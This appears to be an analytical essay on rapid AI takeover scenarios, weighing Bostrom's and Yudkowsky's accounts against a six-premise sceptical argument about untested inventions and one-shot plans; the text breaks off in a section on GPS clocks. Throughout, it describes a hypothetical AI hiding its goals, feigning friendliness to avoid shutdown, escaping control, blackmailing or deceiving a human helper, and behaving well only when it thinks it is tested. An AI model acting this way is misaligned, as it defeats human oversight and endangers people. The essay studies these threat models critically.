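# One-shot plans in rapid AI takeover scenarios: new weapons, no rehearsal and the case for doubt

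## The rapid takeover story and its main versions

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against the will of humans, who cannot take it back. Writers on AI risk disagree about how abrupt it would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' published views and includes accounts at both extremes. In the slow ones, people hand economic, political and social functions to AI systems bit by bit until humans no longer control any of them. In the fast ones, a single system behaves cooperatively for a while and then seizes power. It usually does this by inventing a technology that nobody else has, preparing in secret, and winning in one stroke.

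The AI in the fast account is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The usual explanation of its origin goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In a fast takeoff, this process carries an AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes to weeks, too quickly for society to respond. A slow takeoff would last months or years. Pimpale explains in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the first system through a fast takeoff could reach technologies that are otherwise decades away while its rivals make almost no progress, whereas in a slow takeoff several projects would advance together and none would get far ahead. Pimpale thinks today's language models suggest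 a slow takeoff.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough that its holder would win control of the world if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase, and his definition doesn't require the holder to be willing to use the advantage. Pimpale prefers to count only advantages that the holder would plausibly use, since a democratic government, for example, would not kill most of humanity to win. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for an AI that places no value on people.

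### Four phases and six superpowers

Bostrom gave the story its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, set out the story's four phases in *Superintelligence 8*, her guide to the relevant chapter.

Before criticality, human researchers do most of the work on a "seed" AI, which gradually becomes useful for improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes the main source of its own progress, and the resulting intelligence explosion makes it strongly superintelligent. During covert preparation, it draws up a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly so that its programmers do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it needs to. Overt implementation begins when the AI is so capable that it no longer has any reason to hide. It then pursues its goals openly and may start by killing the humans to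 remove opposition.

Six abilities, which Bostrom calls superpowers, carry the AI through these phases:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and talking its way out of human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
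- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. But the AI need not start with all the superpowers, because it could use one to develop another. For example, an AI that is good enough at AI research could build its own social skills.

Technology research is one of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, and nothing in his four phases requires the decisive move to be a new weapon. He says he reaches his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means" a superintelligence would choose, provided that the AI has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. This makes the argument hard to attack at any single point. It also makes the argument depend heavily on the strategizing superpower, which has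 to supply a plan good enough to stake everything on. Holden Karnofsky restated Bostrom's list in plainer words in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* and called it the "standard" argument. His version makes the assumption about planning easier to see, because one of the abilities he lists is making sure never to try a takeover that humans might detect and stop.

### From a week in 2008 to a single second in 2022

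Eliezer Yudkowsky told a more specific story six years before Bostrom's book, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Yudkowsky begins with the jump in intelligence, which he explains by comparison with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team started it up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, which was enough to double the reaction's intensity every two minutes, because about 1,200 generations of neutrons pass in that time and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction still changed abruptly at the threshold. In Yudkowsky's analogy,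 *k* is the number of further self-improvements that each self-improvement triggers. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to fewer than 1,700 in total before the chain ends, while at 1.0006 the chain grows until something else stops it.

The analogy shows how steady work could produce a sudden jump, but it gives no reason to think *k* would be above 1 for an AI. Yudkowsky admits he has no precise calculation, only the opinion that sharp jumps are likely.

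Yudkowsky next addresses the objection that a mind, however fast it thinks, can act only as fast as the people or machines that carry out its orders. He supposes a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, for which a subjective year passes in 31 seconds. He argues that such a mind would put all its creativity into gaining "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world at large scale and at its own speed. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. Whether such machines are feasible is disputed.

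In the story, the AI gets its first crude device through ordinary commercial suppliers and one human helper, whom it has paid, blackmailed or fooled. That device builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky guesses that the whole process might take about a week, or some 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI. After that, the AI doesn't need robot armies or economic pressure, because it acts so fast that people lose before they can react.

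He warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though readers tend to find detailed stories more convincing. He calls his route one imaginable pathway and adds that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another. He also doubts that the truth about a superintelligence would take the form of a story at all. He thinks the best comparison is the gap between species, such as that between a wolf and a human with a gun, because the wolf could not describe how it is going to lose.

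Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the thinking that people can.) The scenario again involves suppliers and an unwitting helper, but this time the machines spread across the world unnoticed and everybody dies at once. He calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone, meaning the least one should expect. He thinks existing analysis already shows that nanotechnology could do at least this much, which would be enough, and that a real superintelligence would find something as good or better. He also treats the ending as a minimum, since losing to such a system looks to him "at least as deadly as" everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

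Calling the scenario a lower bound helps Yudkowsky because anyone who finds a flaw in one step then has to explain why a much better thinker could not have found a way around it. But the scenario is a lower bound only if it would work. If the machines cannot exist, or if nobody could get them right without years of laboratory work, it is just another guess. The case then has to rest on the broader claim that a sufficiently capable mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to reach overwhelming power without human infrastructure.

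### Which parts the authors need

Both authors describe an AI that conceals its aims, gains some capacity that people lack, and acts only when opposition can no longer stop it, after which humanity gets no second chance. They rely on these elements to very different degrees.

Secrecy is close to essential in both versions. Bostrom makes it a separate phase, and his AI must stay hidden for as long as humans could still switch it off. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI with the wrong goals hides them until it is nearly certain that its first overt strike will succeed. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to do this, because one that reveals itself early is likely to lose.

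Both accounts use the new technology as an example, although it matters more to Yudkowsky's. Bostrom could drop it and keep his four phases. Yudkowsky could replace nanotechnology with something else, and in 2008 he sketched another route, in which the first AI to absorb the internet's computers holds back its rivals by economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation. In his story, nanotechnology frees the AI from depending on human hands and lets it finish before anyone can respond. If critics rule it out, the story would be hard to sustain without something else that does both.

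The single stroke matters least to Bostrom, for whom killing everyone at the outset is only a possibility. Yudkowsky's 2022 version turns on it.

The missing second chance refers mainly to humans. Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" for the first time that people run an AI capable of killing everyone, when they could not go back and correct a mistake in its goals. He says that nearly all of the danger comes from there. The AI would also be attempting something for the first time, but this gets less attention. In one passage of the essay, Yudkowsky writes that nobody could afford to train an AI through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so an AI that managed it would have to generalise far beyond anything it had practised. He concludes that alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, would have to generalise just as far. He assumes that the capability would carry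 over that far, since an AI that could not build nanotechnology this way is not the AI he is worried about.

### Wonder weapons and rival states

National security writers now apply the idea of decisive advantage to countries. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine", in which the first state to build superintelligence uses it to pull ahead in AI research and weapons until it can disarm its rivals with little loss or risk to itself. The expected inventions include missile defences good enough to cancel nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. The doctrine differs from the takeover story in one assumption, that the state keeps control of its AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) connect the two in *Superintelligence and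 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, noting that a superintelligence that escaped control might take the dominant position itself.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the weapons such a state might design "wonder weapons" and doubt that these would be enough for a decisive advantage. By their standard, which is stricter than most, the holder must be able to get its way across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it would also have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues report a similar argument from the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Pimpale cites other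 critics who argue that a wonder weapon may need costly physical experiments and may fail when first used in the field.

Pimpale distinguishes between public and covert capabilities, and how far these doubts apply to an AI takeover depends partly on that distinction. A state can reveal a public capability, as nuclear powers do, and get its way by threat. A covert capability is valuable only while it is secret, so its owner has to use it to benefit from it. A hidden AI's capabilities are covert, so it can't demonstrate them or use them to make others back down without revealing itself. But it may care much less than a government would about retaliation against cities.

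### Whether more intelligence brings more power

All of these versions assume that a large lead in intelligence turns into a large lead in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this assumption soon after Bostrom's book came out, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular command over nature. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had brought no such power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis suggests that an elephant and a mouse may be the better comparison. He also doubted that speed would change much, because a slower machine could eventually do the same things as one that runs ten times faster.

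The rise of humans is one case of what can happen when brains grow. Elephants also evolved large brains but did not come to dominate other species, though this does not show that a superintelligence would be weak.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that Davis overstates Bostrom's claim, since an AI can have a decisive advantage over people without being all-powerful, just as people have one over chimpanzees. Its reply to the elephant and mouse comparison relies mainly on speed. It argues that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about, because a community of AI scientists thinking a million times faster than humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and tens of thousands of years within a week.

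This is a strong answer to the elephant comparison, because an elephant does not think a million times faster than a mouse. It is weaker on the step from intellectual progress to working technology. According to a note to the same reply, if a breakthrough first required a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit the AI more than its thinking speed did, and humans would find it easier to monitor what the AI was doing.

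## What "one-shot" and "novel" mean, and the argument in six premises

Critics of the rapid takeover story believe that most important inventions depend on slow physical work, however fast the inventor thinks. They say a seizure of power has the same problem, because nobody can practise it. Whether they are right depends partly on what has to work the first time, and "one-shot" can mean several things.

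### Designs, operations and plans

"One-shot" can describe a design whose first copy works as intended, or an operation that succeeds the first time people carry it out, even if they have used the equipment for years. It can also describe a plan whose author fixes every step in advance and corrects nothing along the way. Engineers call such a plan open-loop, while a closed-loop plan changes as results come in. A sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, so it waters the lawn even when it is raining, while a heating system with a thermostat is closed-loop.

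In the takeover debate, a one-shot plan is one whose decisive step nobody has tried in full or can repeat if it fails. The plan can still be closed-loop, meaning that whoever carries it out can adjust it along the way. A surgeon attempting an operation nobody has done before, for example, can change course halfway through, even though the patient won't survive a second attempt.

Being able to make corrections does not always save a project. Yudkowsky gives three examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about the human side of the problem ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One is NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander, which could accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The battery had been running for a fixed time after each charge, and the new software would have stopped it at a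 minimum voltage instead, replacing an open-loop rule with a closed-loop one. But the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have repaired the damage, and NASA never regained contact.

NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to go into orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky's other example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. French planners thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through too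 fast for that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* restates this in terms of control theory, saying that a project is lost when it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking's engineers lost the ability to make corrections, Mars Observer's engineers could not see the drift, and the French misjudged the speed of both the drift and the correction.

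An AI carrying out a takeover would face the same limits. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, everyone dies within the same second, so the AI has to make all its corrections beforehand. Bostrom's version gives it more time to make them, because it can keep preparing until it is discovered.

### How new is new?

The mildest kind of novelty is a new combination of tools that already work. In 1940 both sides had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the way the Germans used them surprised the French. New engineering based on known science is a bigger step, because theory explains why the device should work but nobody has built one. New science is harder still, because the builder doesn't have the theory either.

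Yudkowsky explains why the last step matters so much. A space probe starts from an idea that known science strongly implies will work if nothing surprising happens, and the engineers take enormous care to prevent surprises. The same engineers would refuse to make a virus that reverses ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished product would look like for their careful methods to be useful.

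Even modest novelty causes many failures. A former aerospace engineer, also commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, looked at cubesats, small satellites that universities and others build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to around 20%, partly because builders could buy components that had already flown.

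Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, applies the distinction to the takeover story. Sokolsky looks at some famously fast projects. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. He argues that they all built on decades of earlier work. Technologies that started with little behind them took far longer. Aeroplanes reached mass production 27 years after the Wright brothers' first efforts, and mRNA vaccines reached it 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA.

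The vaccine is on both of Sokolsky's lists, at 45 days and at 36 years, so the length of a project depends heavily on where the count starts. He gives the atomic bomb 40 years by starting from Einstein's work on relativity. Starting from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 would have given less than seven. An AI would begin with everything people know now, so the important measure is how far its weapon lies beyond current knowledge, which is hard to judge for a weapon nobody has described.

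### The atomic bomb and the Moon landing

The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for a decisive new weapon. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having exploded one like it before, and it worked. The plutonium bomb it dropped on Nagasaki three days later used a design it had already tested in the New Mexico desert on 16 July.

Manhattan Project scientists did not test the uranium bomb before it was used because its mechanism was simple, they trusted their calculations, and there was barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The plutonium design was much more intricate, and they were unsure enough that it would work to use scarce plutonium on a test.

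The Hiroshima bomb was a new weapon of enormous power and it worked the first time, but only the full explosion was untried. Scientists had measured the uranium's properties in the laboratory and tested the mechanism with inert material, and aircrews had dropped dummy bombs. The scientists had also planned to use the same simple design for plutonium, until measurements in 1944 on the first samples from a reactor showed that it would not work. An AI that skipped the measurements as well as the final test would be attempting something harder than the Hiroshima bomb.

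The two raids show that a design's test record is a poor guide to how the operation will go. The Hiroshima raid went almost exactly to plan with an untested design, while the Nagasaki raid nearly failed with a tested one. A faulty pump left some of the bomber's fuel unusable, an accompanying aircraft missed the rendezvous, and smoke and cloud hid the intended target, the city of Kokura. The crew went on to Nagasaki and dropped the bomb well away from its aiming point. They could switch targets because their orders named a second one, so the plan was at least partly closed-loop.

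Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, in July 1969, after NASA had rehearsed nearly everything else. Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Only the final descent, touchdown and take-off from the Moon remained untried.

Even then, the crew and controllers had to make corrections. The lander's computer raised alarms on the way down. Two weeks earlier, controllers had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm, and they had since worked out which alarms they could ignore. Neil Armstrong then found that the computer was steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders, where an open-loop landing might well have ended, and he took over to reach smoother ground.

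Apollo 11 was therefore a first-time success only in a narrow sense. It also had no opponent, and by August 1945 Japan could do little to stop a lone bomber. An AI trying to seize power would have to expect people to fight back once they understood what was happening.

### Carlsmith on first critical tries

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He points out that almost anything can be a critical try, and that having a single try is frightening only if there is some reason to expect failure. If you sip from a new bottle of water and it is poisoned, you won't get to learn from the mistake, but this doesn't matter much because the water is almost certainly fine. The same goes for a small experiment near a supervolcano, even though an eruption might kill everyone.

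Carlsmith adds that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, by working on similar problems with less at stake until they have learned enough to be confident. He sees the core worry about AI as the possibility that this won't work, perhaps because the AIs would be working against the people testing them. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay accepts that experience helps. He says that earlier probes helped Mars Observer get as far as it did, but that the help was not enough.

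The same test applies to an AI planning a takeover. The plan could still work with only one try, but the AI would need some way to learn enough beforehand.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and he divides such advantages into four types:

- unilateral: one AI agent could take over if it tried, without help from any other AI agent
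- coordination: a set of AI agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so
- short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought power within a fairly short time, even without coordinating
- long-term correlation: the same would happen if they did so over a fairly long time

He counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share goals and an origin, so a "unilateral" takeover could involve a very large number of copies.

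The classic one-shot plan is unilateral. A single agent facing a world that can still resist it needs much more power, and a secret invention is one way to get it quickly. But the definition of "unilateral" doesn't require the agent to win in a single step, and one with a large enough lead could win gradually.

AIs may be able to gain an advantage by coordinating, without inventing anything. Carlsmith expects people to rely on powerful AIs for cybersecurity, defence and supervising other AIs, in which case the AIs would already hold much of the world's power. If they acted together against humans, they would still be attempting the operation for the first time, and they might have only one chance before people cut them off from each other.

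The correlation types don't require a common plan. A war or natural disaster might make it worthwhile for many AIs to grab power at once, or one AI's open attempt might prompt others to join in. The attempts might also be spread over a longer period, with one AI escaping in one country and another elsewhere six months later. Humans would lose control if they failed to contain enough of them. Any single attempt could fail without settling the outcome. Carlsmith thinks this long-term type is easier to prevent because people have more time to deal with each case.

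Doubts about one-shot plans therefore apply mainly to unilateral takeovers. In coordinated takeovers they apply only to the operation itself, and they hardly apply to other kinds of takeover.

### The sceptical argument

Critics of the rapid takeover story usually make only part of the argument. In full, it has six premises:

1. A rapid takeover needs power that existing tools do not give.
2. That power must come from an unprecedented invention.
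3. Nobody can make such an invention work without physical tests.
4. The tests would take a long time, or people would notice them.
5. The AI could not rehearse the seizure of power itself, and it would go wrong.
6. A failed attempt would end the AI's chances.

The conclusion is that a rapid, secret takeover in a single stroke would very probably fail, and that an AI able to see this would not try one. This does not rule out a slower takeover, or one that people could see happening but fail to stop.

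Sokolsky argues for several of the premises. On the third, he says Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that an AI could carry out its plan without the trial and error that human inventors need. On the fourth, he thinks an AI would need people to carry out its experiments until it had machines of its own, and he predicts that replacing people in its supply chains would take at least 30 years. On the sixth, he expects that people who survived a failed attempt would turn against every machine capable of running such an AI.

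He also considers an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, and so wouldn't need to replace the workers who keep its computers running. He replies that its quicker ways of killing everyone either need decades of development too or are things humans could already do without its help. The second part of his reply is a problem for the first premise, because if existing tools are enough for humans to cause a catastrophe, they may be enough for an AI. Killing everyone is easier than taking over and surviving, but the outcome would be no better for people.

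Yudkowsky accepts something close to the fourth premise when the AI is on humanity's side. In the essay on MIRI's website, he imagines using a friendly AI to destroy the world's specialised AI chips so that nobody could build a dangerous AI. He says the friendly AI's operators would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice.

Premises 1 to 4 are about the invention, and premises 5 and 6 are about the seizure. Either group alone would be enough to cast doubt on the rapid takeover story, so a defender has to refute at least one premise in each.

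If the first or second premise is false, the AI doesn't need a new weapon, so the difficulty of inventing one doesn't matter. If the third is false, the AI can build the weapon without testing it. In all these cases, a sceptic can still point to the difficulty of seizing control. The fourth premise could be only partly true, if the tests took years but nobody noticed them. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline would then be impossible, but Bostrom's covert preparation would just take longer. People can also notice a test without understanding it. Many saw the flash of the New Mexico test from far away, and the army told them that an ammunition store had blown up.

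If the fifth premise is false, the whole case depends on the invention. The sixth premise affects both groups. An AI that survived its failures could use them as the tests that the third premise requires, as long as people did not learn from them faster than it did.

Suppose someone thinks each premise is 80% likely to be true and treats them all as independent. The probability that all four premises in the invention group are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the probability that both premises in the seizure group are true is 0.8², or 64%. The chance that at least one group holds is about 79%.

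But the premises are not really independent, because an AI clever enough to do without experiments might also be clever enough to foresee what could go wrong in the seizure. If the two groups tended to fail together, the combined figure would fall towards 64%. The sceptic's case is stronger if the invention and the seizure are difficult for different reasons.

### Does the principle apply to both sides?

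One premise of the argument is that complicated new things rarely work the first time. Yudkowsky assumes this too, but he applies it to humans. In his essay for MIRI, he says people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also says they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months with a textbook from a century in the future explaining the simple methods that work. They have neither, so he expects them to fail. An AI inventing an unprecedented weapon wouldn't have such a textbook either.

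A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* asked whether the same curse would make an AI's first takeover attempt fail. One answer was that both sides in a war have only one try, and one of them often wins. Germany's 1940 plan was a gamble it could not have repeated, and it succeeded. To win, a side only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent.

Another commenter noted that the odds are closer to even in a single contest than in a series. A player with a 70% chance of winning each game would win a best-of-five match about 84% of the time. On that reasoning, being limited to a single attempt helps the weaker side, which would be the humans.

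Someone else thought the difference in intelligence was too large for this to matter, since nobody worries about having only one game of chess against a baby. The reader who had asked the question replied that a player can check a chess game entirely in their head, whereas human society is full of feedback that nobody understands well, and the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people respond to one. This reply seems right for an AI only somewhat more capable than people, but it is less clear that it holds for one as far ahead of them as an adult is of a baby.

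The two tasks also differ in how much can be learned from testing. An AI might try to work out whether it is in a test, which, as one of the longer comments points out, a rocket doesn't do. It could then behave well only while it thinks people are checking. That makes aligning an AI harder to practise than building a machine, and it is a fair reason to be more pessimistic about the humans' task than about the AI's invention. It doesn't make seizing power any easier to practise, because the AI would be dealing with people, who also change their behaviour when they realise what is going on. The AI would also have to hide its tests, while human researchers can run theirs openly for years.

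The same commenter guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of passing one first critical try if the usual optimism were their only handicap. The chance of passing two independent tries would then be about 44%. The chances multiply in the same way for a takeover plan that needs both an invention and a seizure of power to work the first time. An AI might have much better odds on each, but showing this requires an argument about its abilities.

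*The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts those abilities. It argues that training removes the flaws that matter for an AI's main tasks but leaves others, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. It predicts that an AI will be especially flawed at things it was not meant to do, such as conquering the planet. An objection on the same page is that developers may well train AIs in many of the skills that conquest needs, including strategic planning and getting people to do what they want.

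Yudkowsky assumes that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. A plausible reason is that false beliefs about chemistry lead to failures that reveal the mistake, while bad goals don't get corrected in this way. But these failures only show up when somebody tests the beliefs, so an AI would get the least correction when building a weapon that has to work the first time, without experiments.

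A sceptic who said that no AI could get a takeover right the first time, but trusted developers to align a superintelligence the first time, would need to explain the difference. Sokolsky is fairly consistent on this point. He summarises, without disputing, Yudkowsky's case that people cannot train a safe AI, and disagrees only about what the AI could do next.

One can consistently expect both alignment and takeover to fail on the first try, though. Developers might build an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI might then fail in its attempt to take over. People would then be able to correct the alignment failure and try again. They need to get alignment right the first time only if a misaligned AI could succeed in its first attempt at takeover.

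Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* describes knowing which projects are too hard to attempt as the most important skill in fields without second chances. This suggests another answer to the sceptics. A superintelligence with that skill would look for a plan made of parts it had good reason to trust, even if that plan took longer or looked less impressive, rather than stake everything on an invention it couldn't check. The third premise could then be true, but the AI would avoid the problem by choosing a plan that made the second premise false.

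## Whether reasoning can replace experiments

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can make an unprecedented invention work without physical tests. Nikita Sokolsky defends this premise in *Contra EY*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, accept that a superintelligence would have to run some tests, but expect it to need far fewer than people do. Other writers have asked what a good enough thinker could learn only from experiments.

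### Sokolsky's thirty years

Sokolsky takes his examples of fast projects from a list on the website of Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. The list includes the jet fighter and the COVID-19 vaccine, as well as the first nuclear submarine, which took 3.2 years, and the iPod, which reached shops 290 days after the first designs.

His second list covers inventions with little earlier work behind them. It includes submarines, which took 63 years to get from a proof of concept in 1800 to a boat that could sink a warship. LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for commercial lighting, and digital photography took about 30 to overtake film on cost and quality. He estimates from these intervals that an AI would need at least 30 years to stop depending on human hands.

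The intervals depend on where the count starts, as the atomic bomb showed, and on where it ends. The bomb's interval ends with its first use, the aeroplane's with mass production, and the digital camera's when it became cheaper than film. By Sokolsky's own figures, the Wright brothers had a working aircraft after four years, and mass production took another 23. An AI that needed only one working weapon could stop long before mass production.

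A commenter on the post points out that for much of those 63 years there was little pressure to develop submarines, and that inventors often had to wait for better materials, so testing explains only part of the delay. The commenter would start counting when people began deliberate work on the problem, though that date is often hard to find. The commenter could also imagine an AI that appeared in 1760 taking 80 years to establish itself because, unlike an AI that appeared today, it would have little physics to read and no computers to expand into.

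The 30-year figure therefore doesn't measure how long testing takes. The lists do support the weaker claim that trial and error is needed, because every project on them involved people building things and finding out what was wrong with them. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need plenty of trial and error, but doubted that it would be as slow as people are unless it had to work in secret.

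### Ways to save on tests

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the question *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They grant that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for test results. But they think extra reasoning can replace many tests and speed up others.

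Their boldest suggestion is that a good enough thinker can often skip a test because older observations already contain the answer. They compare this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Such training works, but the simulators depend on engineers' earlier measurements of motors, joints and friction. Developers also vary those values at random during training because they don't know exactly what the real robot will encounter.

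If a test is unavoidable, there may be a quicker one that is just as reliable. Or the AI could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. If each test is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests will be right about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the tests all share a flaw. For example, 25 trials of a drug in mice will all mislead if mice react to it differently from people.

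Another option is to test many things at once and separate their effects afterwards, as statisticians already do. Seven yes-or-no choices give 128 possible combinations, but a statistician can estimate the effect of each choice from eight well-chosen trials, provided that no choice changes the effect of another. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast mind could make do with much messier data than people can, since the extra analysis would take it little time. It would still need data that differed depending on which explanation was true.

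They also suggest building equipment that runs experiments faster and takes instructions directly from the AI. This is their best answer to Sokolsky's point about human hands, but people would probably have to build the first such equipment.

Their main example of researchers working on a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which planned to take 15 years and spend $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and machines. Those improvements made it faster to read DNA, but nobody found a way to avoid reading it, because a genome is full of evolutionary accidents that no one could deduce from chemistry. The project also left out about 8% of the genome that its methods could not handle, which scientists did not finish until 2022.

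Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly because it takes almost no effort. Space engineers can't, so they think much harder about each design and give their probes general-purpose instruments that can run experiments nobody had thought of before launch. This is good evidence that people test more than they need to when testing is easy. But space engineers still test parts on the ground, and even with those tests NASA lost Viking 1 and Mars Observer.

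### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's most detailed example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say that eight years passed before anyone tested it on new data, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and measured how far the Sun's gravity bent the stars' light. They think the wait held up no real science, because the theory had already passed a test on old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounted for the difference. Scientists gave the theory less credit for this because the data came first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that discounting old data in this way guards against scientists' hindsight, bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner would not need to do it.

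The eight years make sense only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how much the Sun would bend starlight. The theory he completed in 1915 predicted twice as much. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* notes that bad weather and the First World War had foiled earlier attempts to measure the effect, perhaps fortunately, since Einstein later changed his prediction. A successful expedition in 1914 would have contradicted him. But he found the right value by finishing the theory, without needing an expedition to show that the old value was wrong.

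Yudkowsky and Soares add that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was correct well before 1919. But Earman and Glymour (1980) found no evidence that many British physicists had come to favor it by then, even though they knew about its explanation of Mercury's orbit. Treschman (2015) thinks that scientists accepted the theory too early and that the evidence from bent starlight was not sufficient until 1928.

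This history doesn't settle what an ideal reasoner could have concluded from Mercury alone. Philosophers still disagree about how much new predictions should count. The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks novelty matters only when it makes a test more severe, which roughly means harder for a false theory to pass. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* replies to her and argues for preferring, other things being equal, data that the theorist did not use to build the theory. If severity is what counts, Mercury was a good test, because general relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit the orbit.

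The history of clocks gives Yudkowsky and Soares stronger support. In *Secret Clocks*, the historian Kaiser (2026) explains that Einstein correctly worked out how motion and gravity affect clocks by reasoning from a few principles rather than from observations of the effects. Physicists had no compelling evidence that moving clocks run slow until around 1940, and no widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect until 1959–60, about half a century after Einstein predicted it.

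But even if old data confirm a theory, a machine based on it may not work when somebody builds it. General relativity is a compact law, and planets moving through nearly empty space are about as simple a test of it as nature provides. A machine depends on such laws and on many facts about its parts. The engineers who built the Global Positioning System (GPS) learned this when they had to apply Einstein's theory in hardware.

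### The switch on the first GPS satellite

A GPS receiver works out its position from time signals that satellites send from their atomic clocks. A satellite's speed makes its clock run slower than one on the ground, but the weaker gravity in orbit makes it run faster. The gravity effect is larger for GPS, so the clock gains about 39 microseconds a day. If engineers ignored this, positions would drift by more than 11 kilometres a day.

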